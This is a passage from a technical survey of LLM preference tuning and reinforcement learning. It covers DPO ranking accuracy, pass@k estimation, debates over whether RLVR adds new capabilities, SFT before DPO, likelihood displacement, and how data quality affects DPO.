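On HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm, all five models do worse than guessing. Length probably explains most of this, since every extra token lowers a response's probability and graders tend to choose longer responses. The same models score between 49% and 55% on these datasets when the geometric mean of the token probabilities is used instead of their product. However, Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to sample from these length-corrected probabilities, so the corrected scores don't describe the text a user would see.

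The ranking accuracy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, is within two points of Llama 2 7B's on both datasets. Llama 2 7B is much better at answering questions, so ranking accuracy on these pairs is a poor measure of how often a model writes a good response. The models being tested did not write most of the responses they rank. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models wrote those in HH-RLHF, a mixture of language models wrote those in UltraFeedback, and two other datasets consist of posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange.

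The 60% figure also needs care because accuracy varies widely between datasets. On Synthetic Instruct GPT-J, tuned models reach 75% to 80%, and up to 95% with the length correction. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, and the study counts an example as correct only if the model ranks all four in the right order. Random guessing would succeed one time in 24, or about 4%, and the models score 1% to 2% without the length correction.

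DPO changed Zephyr's ranking accuracy by less than one point on each dataset in the table. Is the KL penalty responsible? Chen and colleagues answer this by computing the ranking accuracy that perfect training would reach. If a share α of graders prefers the chosen response, the optimum multiplies the reference's odds between the two responses by

[α/(1 − α)]^(1/β)

When three out of four graders prefer the same response and β = 0.1, the multiplier is 3^10, or about 59,000. On AlpacaFarm, where four people judged each pair, the calculation gives Zephyr an ideal ranking accuracy of 90% to 100% as β falls from 10 to 0.01. Its measured accuracy was 42%. The penalty alone would leave few pairs in the wrong order, so most of the shortfall must have other causes.

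However, the ideal figures are generous. The calculation treats a unanimous vote of four as a 99.9% preference, which is far more than four votes can establish. It also assumes training on these pairs, whereas Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, so part of the gap is an ordinary failure to generalize to new data.

### Why DPO leaves wrong rankings in place

Chen and colleagues prove a simple condition for DPO to correct a wrongly ranked pair. Let c be the logarithm of π_ref(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_w|x), which is positive when the reference favours the rejected response. The DPO loss on the pair can be rewritten as

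loss = −log σ( β · ( log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] + c ) )

The policy ranks the pair correctly when the first logarithm inside the brackets is at least zero. This happens exactly when

loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

The table below shows the condition at β = 0.1. The last column gives the pair's weight in the DPO gradient when the ranking becomes correct, compared with its weight at the start of training.

| c | How much the reference favours the rejected response | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Remaining gradient weight |
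|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | equally probable | 0.69 | 100% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 0.31 | 54% |
| 20 | 485 million times | 0.13 | 24% |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ times | 0.007 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ times | 0.00005 | 0.009% |

Small differences per token can produce these extreme-looking ratios. If two responses have 200 tokens each and the rejected one's tokens are on average 10% more probable, c is about 20. Extra length has a similar effect. Fifty additional tokens at an average probability of 0.5 add about 35 to c.

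The gradient weight helps explain why badly misranked pairs stay in the wrong order. The weight depends on the implicit rewards, not on the ranking, so these pairs start with the same weight as all others. Their weight then shrinks as their loss falls, often long before the ranking changes.

The theorem restates the loss and does not prove that training can't lower it enough. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each model, and tracked the rankings of 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily, but when the held-out loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference had ranked wrongly. The other models and seeds behaved similarly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only after much longer training, when the model was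 already overfitting.

The models had trained on these pairs, so a failure to generalize can't explain the result. The pairs with the largest c were much longer than the easy ones, as the arithmetic on length suggests. All nine runs used a single dataset, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

Changing the loss doesn't automatically help. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, trains the policy to shift the log-ratio of the two responses by a fixed 1/(2τ), where τ plays the role of β. If c, the reference model's log-ratio in favor of the rejected response, is larger than that shift, the policy still ranks the pair wrongly when the IPO loss is zero. At τ = 0.1, this happens for any pair whose rejected response is more than about 150 times as probable as the chosen one under the reference model.

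Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on the chosen responses first, but this did not significantly raise ranking accuracy either. They find this unsurprising, because imitating the chosen response gives a model no information about how that response compares with the rejected one.

### Better rankings and worse responses

A developer could flip more rankings by lowering β. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of doing so in the Mistral 7B runs whose benchmark scores appear earlier. They measured rankings on held-out pairs from a version of UltraFeedback with two responses per prompt.

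| β | Accuracy of the implicit reward | Ranking accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.500 | 0.435 | 7.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.718 | 0.495 | 14.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.744 | 0.513 | 13.29 |
| 0.02 | 0.746 | 0.544 | 16.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.751 | 0.605 | 16.25 |
| 0.005 | 0.766 | 0.704 | 12.36 |

At β = 0.1, DPO nearly doubled the benchmark score, but the tuned model still assigned the preferred response the higher probability in slightly fewer than half the pairs. Its implicit reward ranked 72% of pairs correctly. The model had learned a good deal about which responses graders prefer, and its own writing had improved, but training did little to change which of two given responses it assigned the higher probability.

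From β = 0.01 to β = 0.005, ranking accuracy rose by another ten points while the score fell by almost four. The Tulu 2 model gives an even clearer warning. Its ranking accuracy rose to 0.605 at β = 0.01, where it scored below its starting level, and to 0.680 at β = 0.005, where its output degenerated. (All these runs used the SFT model as its own reference, and the best β was different when Liu and colleagues put another model in that place.)

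They also trained the Mistral model on a loss that uses no reference model and rewards a response simply for being probable. The resulting model had a ranking accuracy of 0.697, well above the best DPO model's 0.605, but it scored only 12.84 and its responses were about twice as long.

Chen and colleagues saw the same reversal within a single training run. They had GPT-4 judge 500 responses at various points while Pythia 2.8B trained. At first the model's win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Later, as the weights moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving. They suspect that pushing the margin between given responses too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

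Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor goal for preference tuning, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend it as a measure of quality. It is more useful for checking data. Before training, a developer can compute c for every pair and find those that DPO is unlikely to reorder. A pair with a large c may still be useful, because the model may learn from it which features graders like. Low ranking accuracy on texts the reference did not write is not evidence that it rarely writes good responses, so a developer has to sample from it to find out how often it does.

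### Estimating success from samples

If a developer draws n responses to a prompt and c of them are correct (c is now a count), the natural estimate of the success probability p is c/n. For pass@k, it is tempting to put this estimate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, but the result is too low on average. The standard estimator, which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, also use, is

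pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all groups of k samples that contain no correct response. With ten samples, two of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups, of which 56 contain no success, so the estimate is 78%. The simpler formula gives 67%. Researchers compute this for each problem and then average.

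An average success rate hides how success is distributed across problems. A model that solves each problem in 10% of samples has a pass@256 of practically 100%. A model that always solves one problem in ten and never solves the rest has the same average success rate but a pass@256 of 10%, so for most prompts it produces no correct samples for preference tuning to build on.

Many prompts yield no success at all. Setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

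p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

If all 300 samples fail, p is at most about 1%. With eight samples, a common number per prompt in reinforcement learning, the bound is 31%, and with 1,024 it is 0.3%. These bounds apply to a single prompt. If a developer instead draws one response to each of 300 prompts and all fail, the average success probability across prompts is at most about 1%, but a few prompts may have a much higher probability.

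Three hundred failures are weak evidence about whether a reference is good enough. In the worked example at β = 0.1, a good response with a reference probability of one in 200 reaches 99% at the optimum, while one with a probability of one in a million reaches only 2%, and both probabilities are consistent with 300 failures. A developer would need about 66,000 samples without a success to show that the probability is below that example's break-even point of about one in 22,000. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore proposes measuring "effective" support, which is whether successes appear within the number of samples a training run can feasibly draw.

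Sampling settings also affect the results. Many evaluations lower the temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and use top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens at each step. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. These settings make the sampled distribution narrower than the π_ref in the formula, so a response that never appears in the samples may still have a small positive probability under the model itself.

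### Repeated samples before and after reinforcement learning

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer to a math problem or runs tests on code. The models included Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B.

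With one attempt per problem, the trained models did much better than their base models. As the number of attempts, k, grew to the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. The pattern was similar on code and visual problems.

The effect was smaller in their own training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and tested it on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on the easier MATH500. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in percent.

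| Training steps | Training problems | Held-out Omni-MATH | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

After 150 steps, pass@1 on MATH500 had more than doubled, and pass@256 was one point above the base model's. The base model's lead on held-out Omni-MATH appeared gradually and reached about five points, or some 43 problems, by step 450. Reinforce++, one of six algorithms compared, ended slightly above the base model at k = 256 on all three sets. The claim that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones at large k is therefore too strong for these runs. The table does show very large gains at k = 1 and small, mostly negative changes at k = 256.

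The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a set of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed.

A model may reach the right number by wrong reasoning, which could inflate such counts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems, those with a success rate below 5%. Of the 25 that the base model had answered, 24 had at least one valid solution, as did 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME, they checked only about half a dozen problems per model and found a valid solution for most of them.

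They conclude that the trained models' solutions were already present in the base models. They also tested perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is for a model. The trained model's responses were about as predictable for the base model as its own most typical responses. This test used only two problems, with 16 responses each. It also measured average predictability per token, which can be high even for a long response that the model would almost never produce.

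The formula for the optimum predicts that pass@k can only rise, even at large k, because the optimum raises the total probability of correct responses on every prompt where that probability lies between zero and one. But pass@256 fell even on the training problems, so the decline must come from the training process, perhaps through something like the coverage collapse that Huang and colleagues describe. Most of these runs had no KL penalty, so the base model was only a starting model, not a reference. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. That coefficient is far below the values of β used in preference tuning, so the result doesn't show whether a stronger penalty would preserve rare solutions.

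Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k. This was the result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and was trained on solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It is consistent with the theorem of Foster and colleagues, which does not apply when good responses come from outside the model.

### The dispute over new abilities

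ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, rejects the view that the base model sets the limit. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), ProRL argues that reinforcement learning can lead a model to new solutions and then reinforce them, given unfamiliar reasoning tasks and enough training time. Longer training alone is unlikely to be enough, because pass@256 fell as training continued in the runs of Yue and colleagues. But those runs covered only 450 steps on ordinary competition problems, so they don't show what happens on tasks where the base model has more to learn.

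Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100%. More training on the problem can't raise that figure, but it concentrates probability on the solutions the model samples most. In their run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, continuing from the fifth to the twentieth pass over the training data raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

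Their argument slightly overstates how much can be inferred from one success in eight samples. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will occasionally succeed once in eight samples, but its pass@256 on that problem is only 72%, so training on it can still help.

They then tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 samples. A fair number became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. Some of these changes would occur without any training. If a model has a one in 500 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 times, and a second set of 256 samples would then include a success 40% of the time.

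An experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues avoids that difficulty. They updated the model only on problems for which all eight samples had failed, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Since every response in such a group has a reward of −1, training can only lower the probability of the failed attempts, which raises the probability of other responses, including correct ones. Eight failures can therefore be useful for training, depending on the algorithm. They would provide no training signal in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward.

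*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports a positive result, using an objective based on maximum likelihood instead of the usual average reward. In most of its experiments, pass@k rose above the base model's even at very large k, especially when training stopped early enough. On the 2025 AIME, the trained model solved three problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained model solved. That is a small number, but together with the experiment on failed problems, the result suggests that the decline in pass@k depends on the training method.

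Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's capability if the model would solve it at least once in unlimited attempts. But language models rarely give a response exactly zero probability, so without top-p sampling almost every problem with a short enough solution meets this definition. Reinforcement learning could then never add a new capability. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about nonzero probabilities and compares models at a large but finite number of samples, which is more useful to a developer.

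Controlled experiments explain more of the conflict. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compares two fine-tuned models on a task that combines facts from memory with facts in the prompt. The first had learned the two skills separately, and the second had practised the combined task. Reinforcement learning gave the first model a lead in pass@k over its earlier version that persisted up to k = 512. The second model's earlier version caught up by k = 32. Reinforcement learning therefore added something new to the first model and amplified existing behaviour in the second.

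However, in experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, Qu found checkpoints that performed every individual step reliably but did not improve under reinforcement learning, because no complete solution appeared among the samples. After a modest amount of supervised training on combined tasks, complete solutions began to appear, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. This matches the concern about weak references, since the models could not improve until supervised training made full solutions more likely.

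*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can help create capabilities but attributes this to what accompanies the reward, such as search, interaction with an environment or new information. This is more an argument about how to describe the results than a prediction on which the two sides would differ. The evidence suggests that standard RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, but that it can extend what a model solves when the training method keeps working on hard problems and complete solutions are not too rare to find.

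### From checkable answers to preferences

Almost all these experiments use answers that a program can check. Preference tuning usually involves responses that differ in quality by degrees, where the grader limits what sampling can measure. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 1% of bad responses. Among 300 samples from a model that never writes a good response, it will accept about three, and the apparent pass@256 will be 92%. A success probability well below the grader's error rate cannot be estimated without checking the accepted responses by hand.

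For graded tasks, researchers can replace pass@k with max@k, the best score among k attempts. *KARL* (2026), which trained an agent to answer questions that require searching for information, reports that after three rounds of reinforcement learning the agent's best of two attempts scored higher than the base model's best of 16. This suggests that training can greatly improve scores on graded tasks over a range of k. But in the comparisons by Yue and colleagues, the base models often caught up only at k in the tens or hundreds, so results up to 16 attempts can't rule out the base model overtaking the agent at larger k. When the grader is a learned reward model, max@k can also be inflated, because more attempts give more chances to find a response that the reward model overrates.

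A fall in pass@256 also matters less for a chat model, because the user normally sees only one response. It still matters if developers plan another round of training or generate many responses and select the best. The limit that Yue and colleagues propose doesn't automatically apply to DPO on a fixed dataset, because the policy doesn't have to find the good responses itself.

The method of measurement carries over better. An AlpacaEval 2 score is roughly a success rate with one sample per prompt. If the Mistral model had a 7.57% chance of winning on every prompt before DPO, and the winning responses had the reward advantage of 1 from the worked example, the exact optimum at β = 0.1 would win more than 99.9% of the time. DPO reached 14% at that β and 16% at best. Either the wins before DPO came from a small number of easy prompts, and good responses were very rare on the rest, or something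 other than the reference's coverage limited the model. One sample per prompt can't distinguish these explanations, but a few hundred samples on each of a few dozen prompts would help considerably.

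## Experiments with supervised fine-tuning on good responses first

If a reference model rarely gives good responses, developers usually fine-tune it on good ones before preference tuning. Rafailov and colleagues recommended SFT on the chosen responses because developers often work with preference pairs that someone else collected and may not have access to the model that wrote the responses. Imitating the chosen responses brings the reference closer to that model.

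Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on the chosen responses in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of 170,000 dialogues, then trained it with DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO model's responses beat the dataset's chosen responses more often than they lost. The DPO model also did about as well as drawing 128 responses from the SFT model and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. Their main comparisons don't include a DPO run without the SFT step, so they don't show how much that step contributed.

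### How imitation changes the reference

SFT on a chosen response lowers −log π(y_w|x), which is a sum over the response's tokens. At each position, the output layer gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If each score could change independently, an update would raise the correct token's score in proportion to one minus its probability and lower every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. The correct tokens with the lowest probabilities would therefore get the largest score increases.

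Small changes in per-token probability compound over a response. If SFT raises the geometric mean probability of a 200-token response's tokens from 0.4 to 0.5, the whole response becomes about 2 × 10¹⁹ times as likely. If SFT raises the total probability of all good responses from one in a million to one in a hundred, the share of good responses at the optimum in the earlier worked example, with β = 0.1, rises from 2% to 99.6%.

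SFT can do this because it has no reference model or KL penalty. With enough data and a flexible enough network, SFT would reproduce the distribution of the chosen responses, even if they were very improbable under the base model.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, derive update formulas that show how much this matters for rare responses. They compare two ways of moving a distribution p towards a target q. Imitation minimizes KL(q ‖ p), and reward-based tuning minimizes KL(p ‖ q). One step of size η changes the log-probability of a response by the following amounts, up to a constant that is the same for all responses:

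imitation: η · (q − p)

reward-based tuning: η · p · (log(q/p) + KL(p ‖ q))

The factor p in front of the second expression makes the update tiny when the response is rare. Suppose there are only two responses, and the target gives the good one a probability of 0.9. If the model gives it 0.5, a step of size 1 raises the log-odds of the good response by 0.8 under imitation and by 1.1 under reward-based tuning. If the model gives it one in a million, the increases are 1.8 and 0.00003.

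Tajwar and colleagues draw a different lesson from these formulas. They prove that reward-based tuning moves probability faster than imitation in several cases, but their theorem assumes that the responses already have a reasonable probability. By the same formulas, imitation works better for very rare responses, provided the developer has good responses to imitate. DPO on a fixed dataset also trains directly on the chosen response, so it avoids the vanishing factor, and its problems after SFT have other causes.

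Supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses barely changes how the model ranks the two responses in a pair. When Tajwar and colleagues trained only on chosen responses, the probability of the rejected ones also rose, probably because both usually share a topic, vocabulary and style. This fits Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that such training did not significantly raise ranking accuracy.

### When the best responses are improbable

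Tajwar and colleagues also tested how well tuning methods perform when the reference model rarely produces the highest-reward responses. In one set of experiments, the reward depended only on the length of a response, which let them control how common the highest-reward responses were.

| Best response | Under the reference | Preference pairs | DPO compared with SFT on chosen responses | Effect of sampling from the current policy |
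|---|---|---|---|---|
| As short as possible | Rare | Similar to the reference's own responses | Much better | Helps |
| Average length, about 203 | Common | Similar to the reference's own responses | About equal | Little effect |
| As short as possible | Rare | 95% of responses cut to short lengths | Much better | Helps more |

All the methods worked when good responses were common. When they were rare, training on chosen responses alone moved the model too slowly, and DPO did much better because it also lowered the probability of the rejected responses. On-policy DPO, with a reward model ranking the samples, did best.

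The experiments with real preference data gave similar results. Tajwar and colleagues tuned Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, and scored the outputs with separate reward models. In both cases, DPO improved the average reward much more than SFT on the chosen responses did.

These results are evidence against the strongest version of the concern about weak references, since the policies did learn to produce responses that had been rare. But length is unusually easy to change. A response that is slightly shorter than usual is only slightly less probable and already earns a higher reward, so the policy can reach very short responses in small steps, whereas it can't reach a proof that needs one unusual idea this way.

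The experiments also don't test whether SFT is useful preparation for DPO, because both methods started from the same reference model. In the Mistral runs, that model had already been through SFT on GPT-3.5 responses. The experiments compared further SFT with DPO and showed that imitation is a poor substitute for preference tuning in these settings.

### How DPO can make the chosen response less likely

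DPO can undo part of what SFT achieved. In the Pythia runs, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell during DPO, although the gap between them grew. In the Mistral runs, the probability of the chosen responses rose. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the data. UltraFeedback often pairs responses from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the two responses in a pair are less alike.

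Good SFT can even make a fall more likely. Suppose that SFT worked perfectly and the reference now matches the distribution of the chosen responses exactly. The average change in their log-probability during DPO is then

average over chosen responses of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

A KL divergence is never negative, so any change to the policy lowers this average. Rafailov and others made this argument in a later paper. Tajwar and colleagues reply that real references don't match the chosen responses this closely. The average also fell in their own runs, where the reference wasn't such a close match.

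Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen response's probability. They looked for it in a very simple setting, where each prompt contained a statement and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the chosen tokens for one pass over the data, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

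| Model | Chosen token | Rejected token | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", "maybe", "no" and "never" |

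The size of the fall in the preferred answer's probability is a poor guide to the harm. Llama 3 almost stopped producing "Yes", but it switched to the same word with different capitalization or spacing. The OLMo model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" often switched to "Yes", the opposite of what the pair was meant to teach.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model represents each word by a single number for how negative it is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". A word's score is this number times an internal value that the network computes from the prompt. Training with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never" changes the internal value in proportion to the difference between their numbers, 1 − 2 = −1. If the internal value changes by −2, the score of "Never" falls by 4 and that of "No" by 2, so the gap between them grows as intended, but the score of "Yes" rises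 by 2. If "Yes", "No" and "Never" started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, "Yes" ends up with 0.76 and "No" with 0.24.

Real models represent words with thousands of numbers, but Razin and colleagues' analysis relies on the same geometry. The more similar the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, the more probability the chosen response tends to lose. They define a similarity score based on this relationship, which a developer can compute for each pair before training.

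In a larger test, training Llama 3 8B Instruct on preference pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented this and worked better than adding an SFT term to the DPO loss.

Coverage can't explain these failures, because the good response was already common in every case. The chosen tokens started with probabilities of 0.65 to 0.99, and the Llama model refused about three in four unsafe requests. So SFT on chosen responses is not enough to protect them during DPO. Razin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they skipped SFT, so SFT didn't cause it. Choosing pairs whose responses differ clearly was the remedy that worked.

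### Where the lost probability goes

If both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show how little control the loss has over which ones. Their three-response example resembles the one by Song and colleagues, but it needs only a single preference pair, in which y₁ beats y₂. If the reference gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the loss is

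log(1 + (π(y₂)/π(y₁))^β)

This reaches its minimum whenever π(y₂) is zero and π(y₁) is positive. A policy that gives y₁ a probability of 0.1 and puts the remaining 0.9 on y₃, a response that appears in no pair, reaches the same minimum as one that always gives y₁.

Xu and colleagues then trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses. In one case they highlight, DPO raised the probability of a response that appeared in none of the preference pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO used a similarly flawed reward model, but the KL penalty on PPO's samples kept such responses rare.

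They expected the problem to be worse when the model's own responses differ from those in the preference pairs. They tested this on SafeRLHF, a dataset whose pairs have separate labels for helpfulness and safety, by varying the starting model and the preference data. They report that DPO improved when the two matched more closely. SFT on the chosen responses is one way to get a closer match. It doesn't change which policies minimize the DPO loss, but it lets DPO start from a model that typically produces responses like those in the data.

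### Pushing down responses that are already improbable

Ren and Sutherland (2024) studied a related problem, which they call the squeezing effect. Their framework traces how training on one text changes the model's predictions for another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes this change as approximately the product of the step size and three other factors: how strongly the loss pushes on the training text, how similar the two texts are as the network processes them, and an adjustment that keeps the probabilities adding up to one. The squeezing effect comes from that adjustment.

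When an update pushes down one token, the scores of all the others rise in proportion to their current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1 that only pushes down the rejected token.

| | Mediocre token | Good token | Rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected token common: before | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| After | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
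| Rejected token rare: before | 0.67 | 0.33 | one in a million |
| After | 0.74 | 0.26 | less than one in a million |

Pushing down a common rejected token frees a lot of probability, some of which goes to the good token. If the rejected token is already rare, there is almost no probability to free, so the update mostly shifts probability from the good token to the mediocre one, which was already the most likely. Tajwar and colleagues describe the same tendency in their analysis of training on rejected responses.

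In DPO, raising the probability of the chosen response can cancel this effect. If each response had its own separate score, the two adjustments would cancel exactly, and the chosen response would always gain. But responses are sequences of tokens, and once the rejected response diverges from the chosen one, its later tokens follow text that the chosen response doesn't contain. Nothing in the pair raises the probability of a better alternative at those positions. Because the network shares its weights, the concentration can then spread to other text.

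A weak reference can also harm DPO when another model wrote the preference pairs. Both responses may then be improbable under the reference, and making the rejected one even less likely raises the probability of whatever the reference already tends to write.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both responses in each pair before DPO. Training on the rejected responses makes them likely enough for DPO to have some probability to take away. SFT on the chosen responses alone partly does this, because it raises the probability of the rejected ones too. But training on both also teaches the model to imitate bad responses, so the remedy depends on the DPO stage being strong enough to reverse this.

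Later work has refined this account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes the squeezing effect to easy rejected responses. DPO's weighting reduces the push on pairs that the model already separates well, but the paper argues that this reduction is often too small. If so, developers could limit the push on rejected responses without adding another SFT stage. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to GRPO, where each token gets a score that can be used to identify harmful updates before they happen.

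### Where good responses come from

SFT needs good responses to imitate. A developer can collect them from people, generate them with a stronger model, or filter them from the model's own samples. Filtering is the easiest to arrange, but it depends on how often the model already gives a good response.

If a developer draws N responses to each prompt and trains on the best one, the chance that this response is good is pass@N, which is at most N times the chance for a single sample. With 64 samples per prompt, a model that imitated the chosen responses perfectly would go from a 1% chance of giving a good response to 47% after one round and nearly 100% after two.

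If the probability of a good response were one in a million, the first round would raise it to only 0.0064%. Further rounds would in principle multiply it again, but a real dataset may contain no good responses to train on. Sampling 64 responses to each of 10,000 prompts would yield fewer than one on average. Filtering can therefore make occasional good responses common, but it can't help much when the model almost never produces them.

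The same arithmetic applies to the chosen responses in a preference dataset if they come from a model similar to the one being trained. Picking the better of two samples at most doubles the share of good ones. This may be why SFT on chosen summaries, which similar models had written, did not significantly improve the GPT-J summarization model of Rafailov and colleagues.

Tajwar and colleagues found that filtering, which trains the policy on the best of several samples, works better when the samples are fresh. In their small artificial problem, the policy improved faster when they drew new samples often, and the difference was larger when the best responses were rare. Some reuse of samples helped, but too much kept the policy close to an outdated version of itself. Filtering also discards the information in bad samples. On-policy DPO uses them as rejected responses, and it learned faster in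 the length experiments.

People and stronger models can supply responses that the model would practically never write, so the limit of N times p doesn't apply. For example, the model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on human demonstrations. Seven scholars, working in three teams, spent about a year collecting answers to questions that language models had answered badly by the standards of Islamic ethics, theology and law. The first team wrote or edited almost all its answers, the second 53% and the third about 90%. The teams took the rest unchanged from language models.

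Experts later judged models trained on the combined data, using new questions from each team's leader. The model with the new SFT data won 80% of judgments on the first team's questions, 33% on the second's and 41% on the third's, compared with 7%, 21% and 16% for a model without it. Automated ratings of the answers' clarity, completeness and similar qualities fit this pattern better than human authorship alone. The first team's answers scored 4.90 out of 5 and the other two teams' scored about 3.9, even though the third team also wrote most of its own answers. But the teams covered different topics, and three teams are too few to separate the causes.

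None of these experiments compares all three sources with the same prompts and model. The argument for using outside responses when the model almost never succeeds relies mainly on the arithmetic and the theorems on search.

### How much the preference pairs add

If SFT on good responses provides most of the improvement, preference tuning may add little. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that the Tulu 3 project had already trained with SFT. They collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a large reward model, so they could vary the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately.

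The table gives results for about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids common misconceptions. Each score is an average over three runs.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| DPO, low chosen and worst rejected | 25.8 | 76.5 | 56.1 |
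| DPO, medium chosen and worst rejected | 26.7 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| DPO, high chosen and worst rejected | 30.9 | 77.0 | 61.3 |
| DPO, best chosen and worst rejected | 36.5 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| DPO, best chosen and high rejected | 33.6 | 76.0 | 58.7 |
| SFT on the best responses only | 35.8 | 74.1 | 57.1 |

Improving the chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval score by almost 11 points, while changing the rejected responses from the worst to the second best lowered it by only three. Since improving the chosen responses also widens the quality gap within a pair, Pan and colleagues ran a further test that kept the gap roughly constant. In that test, improving the chosen responses added 7 to 9 points. When the chosen responses stayed the same, widening the gap added only about one point.

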